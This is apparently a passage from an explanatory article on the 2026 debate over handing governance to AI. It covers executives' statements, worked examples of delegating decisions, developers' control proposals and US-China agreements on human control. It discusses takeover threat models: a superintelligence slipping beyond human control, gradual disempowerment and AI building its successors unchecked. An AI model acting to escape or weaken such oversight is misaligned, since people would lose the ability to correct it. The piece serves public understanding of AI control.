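| People would stop governing themselves | No |

The second objection is that people could meet Alexander's condition, determining "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, and still be wrong. If voters couldn't distinguish an AI that was good enough to rule from one that only seemed to be, having a good one available would be no use to them.

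The last two objections don't settle the matter for everyone, because a large enough benefit might outweigh them. Someone could value self-government and still give it up to prevent a nuclear war, while someone else could refuse to give it up for any benefit.

### The dispute of November 2026

This disagreement became public in the autumn of 2026. On 4 November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported a post by OpenAI's chief executive saying that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". He added that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. Later that month, he said that losing all agency and voice in the future in exchange for a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November,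 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

Neither man named Anthropic, but three days after Wang's post, Mills reported for Axios that AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside that company, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

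The Axios article also quoted several of Amodei's earlier remarks.

- In February 2026, he said that people would want to hand control to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".
- In the same month, he said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries used them first.
- In November 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around.
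- In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.

Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will, and called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" even if it were true. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

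Amodei distinguished governing from specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thinks automating such tasks could save many lives, but he might limit it where it threatens jobs or where AI builds the next generation of AI too independently. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism of the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

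Most of the quoted remarks fit Amodei's distinction. An AI that leads a laboratory isn't governing a country, and "life-critical cases" could mean driving or surgery. The passage about distributing resources is the hardest to fit, because deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. But Amodei offered it as one possibility, and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. In his reply he defended only the remark about weapons, pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models be used in autonomous weapons despite the threat of legal sanctions.

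*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that Axios stood by its report. The report and the denial can both be accurate, since the report mainly describes employees' views and the denial describes their chief executive's. But the evidence about employees is thin, because Axios's sources are anonymous and its article gives no numbers. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside them, but Parekh describes her as drawing on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco. Axios also cited an old internal slide that mentions a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the whole industry, the phrase appeared in brackets within a question by an Anthropic co-founder about the company's vision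 for a better world. That context makes the phrase weak evidence of a policy, though it is still awkward to explain.

### Critics of all the companies

Outside writers disagree about whether to believe Amodei when he denies supporting a handover. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, finds that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of his company.

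thezvi's main complaint is that no AI company has a workable alternative. The companies know that the public doesn't want a handover, so they talk about democracy and hope that somebody will work out the details, perhaps with help from wiser AIs. The only plan thezvi knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI. This criticism applies to Altman and Wang as much as to Amodei. Castro also finds less difference between the companies than their rhetoric suggests, since Altman and Amodei both reject a handover while their companies automate more and more work.

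Ball, who works at OpenAI but speaks only for himself, thinks competition could produce a handover that few people want. In his essay *The Silent Consensus*, he describes the same competitive pressure that drives gradual disempowerment, and he thinks many in the industry privately expect this pressure to end human primacy.

*Obsolete* objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such systems at all. Companies ask the public only how to adjust them. Anthropic once consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but it was free to ignore their answers. In a February interview, Amodei said that representative governments could have input into those principles in the future, but he wouldn't do this today because legislating is slow.

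That remark is hard to reconcile with his argument about autocracy, in which he says speed can't justify giving up legitimacy. He could reply that a company's instructions to its product aren't laws and legislatures remain free to regulate the company. That reply becomes less convincing as more people, and perhaps more government offices, rely on the product.

Even Obsolete sees some merit in letting machines take over where they are better at getting what everybody wants. It objects to a small group of technologists making that choice permanently for everyone else, which is different from individuals choosing to hand over particular decisions.

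### When a task involves governing

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks works well for developing a cancer drug, because patients and doctors mostly agree on what the drug should do, but less well when a task requires choosing between people.

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients. The bed would raise a 75-year-old woman's chance of survival by 60 percentage points, and if she survived she could expect to live another 10 years. It would raise a 35-year-old man's chance by 40 points, and he could expect another 45 years. An AI that maximises lives saved would give her the bed, because it improves her chance of survival more. An AI that maximises years of life would give it to him, because the expected gain is 18 years (0.4 × 45) rather than 6 (0.6 × 10). Matching patients to beds is a routine task, but choosing between these objectives is a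 political decision, and an AI that made it would be governing even if its official job was to manage beds.

Central banks set interest rates to meet an objective given by elected politicians, often an inflation target, but that objective can leave open how quickly to bring inflation down after a sudden rise in prices. Suppose a fast plan would bring a total of 1 point of excess inflation and 3 points of extra unemployment, while a slow plan would bring 3 points of excess inflation and 1 point of extra unemployment. If *w* is how bad a point of unemployment is compared with a point of inflation, the total harm is 1 + 3*w* under the fast plan and 3 + *w* under the slow one, so the fast plan is better only if *w* is below 1. If a legislature published a value for *w*, an AI setting rates would have something close to a technical task. If the legislature left *w* blank, the AI would be deciding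 whether savers or workers bear the harm.

**Military targets.** The laws of war forbid an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for how many deaths are excessive, so an AI that picks targets has to make that judgement or apply one that somebody made in advance. Even with a number fixed beforehand, the system would still have to decide who counts as a civilian and how much a target matters, and nobody can reverse a mistake. Shooting down an incoming missile is easier to delegate because the objective is clear, the target isn't a human being, and there may be no time for a person to decide.

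These cases suggest a better test than the word "task". A decision is safer to delegate when people have already agreed on its aim and can undo a bad result. Choosing human targets meets neither condition. Allocating hospital beds under a published rule partly passes, since the hospital can change the rule but can't bring back a patient who died without a bed. Setting interest rates passes if the legislature supplies the missing value, although a recession is slow and costly to reverse.

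### What developers say AI may control

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. The constitution instructs Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. It also forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power.

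Anthropic's constitution doesn't permanently rule out AI authority. The company expects to give AIs more autonomy as trust in them grows. It considers granting them irrevocable high-stakes power a much bigger step, which calls for extreme caution and which it wants to avoid for now where possible. Amodei's denial is consistent with this, but a critic could reasonably ask what would change the company's mind.

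On 30 November 2026, Amodei added proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Among other measures, they would let regulators block dangerous models and require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from developing its own successor without human involvement, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version. A waiting period gives people time to object but doesn't ensure that they understand what they are approving. This matters because Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and each version speeds up work on the next, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, quoted in The Straits Times.

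On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which says that AI should maximise human empowerment and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (both principles are summarised in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it became too intelligent, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

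OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the safeguards are demanding and an outsider checks them. But a limit that rises whenever developers feel confident enough would restrain them very little, and Altman describes the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

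OpenAI's thresholds limit how intelligent an AI can be, while Anthropic's constitution mostly limits what Claude may do with its intelligence. An AI well below any perplexity threshold could still run a benefits office with no human review, as the much cruder MiDAS did. Limiting intelligence makes more sense as protection against an advisor so persuasive or so hard to understand that human approval means nothing. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman said at a New York Times event in November that companies have to guard against both accidental and intentional transfers of control. Neither company's rules guard against both equally well.

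Altman also warned of two dangers in September, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Humanity could lose the future to AI, or one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. To address the second danger, a promise of "human control" must specify which people would have that control.

### What the United States and China have agreed

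Governments have made narrower promises. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The statement covered only that decision and included no way to check whether either side complied.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to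 Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

The 2024 wording is easier to apply because launching a nuclear weapon is a single act that a particular person can authorise, while military decisions made with AI range from ordering spare parts to choosing whom to kill. Bessent's "involved" is also a weaker standard than "control", since an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it is still involved.
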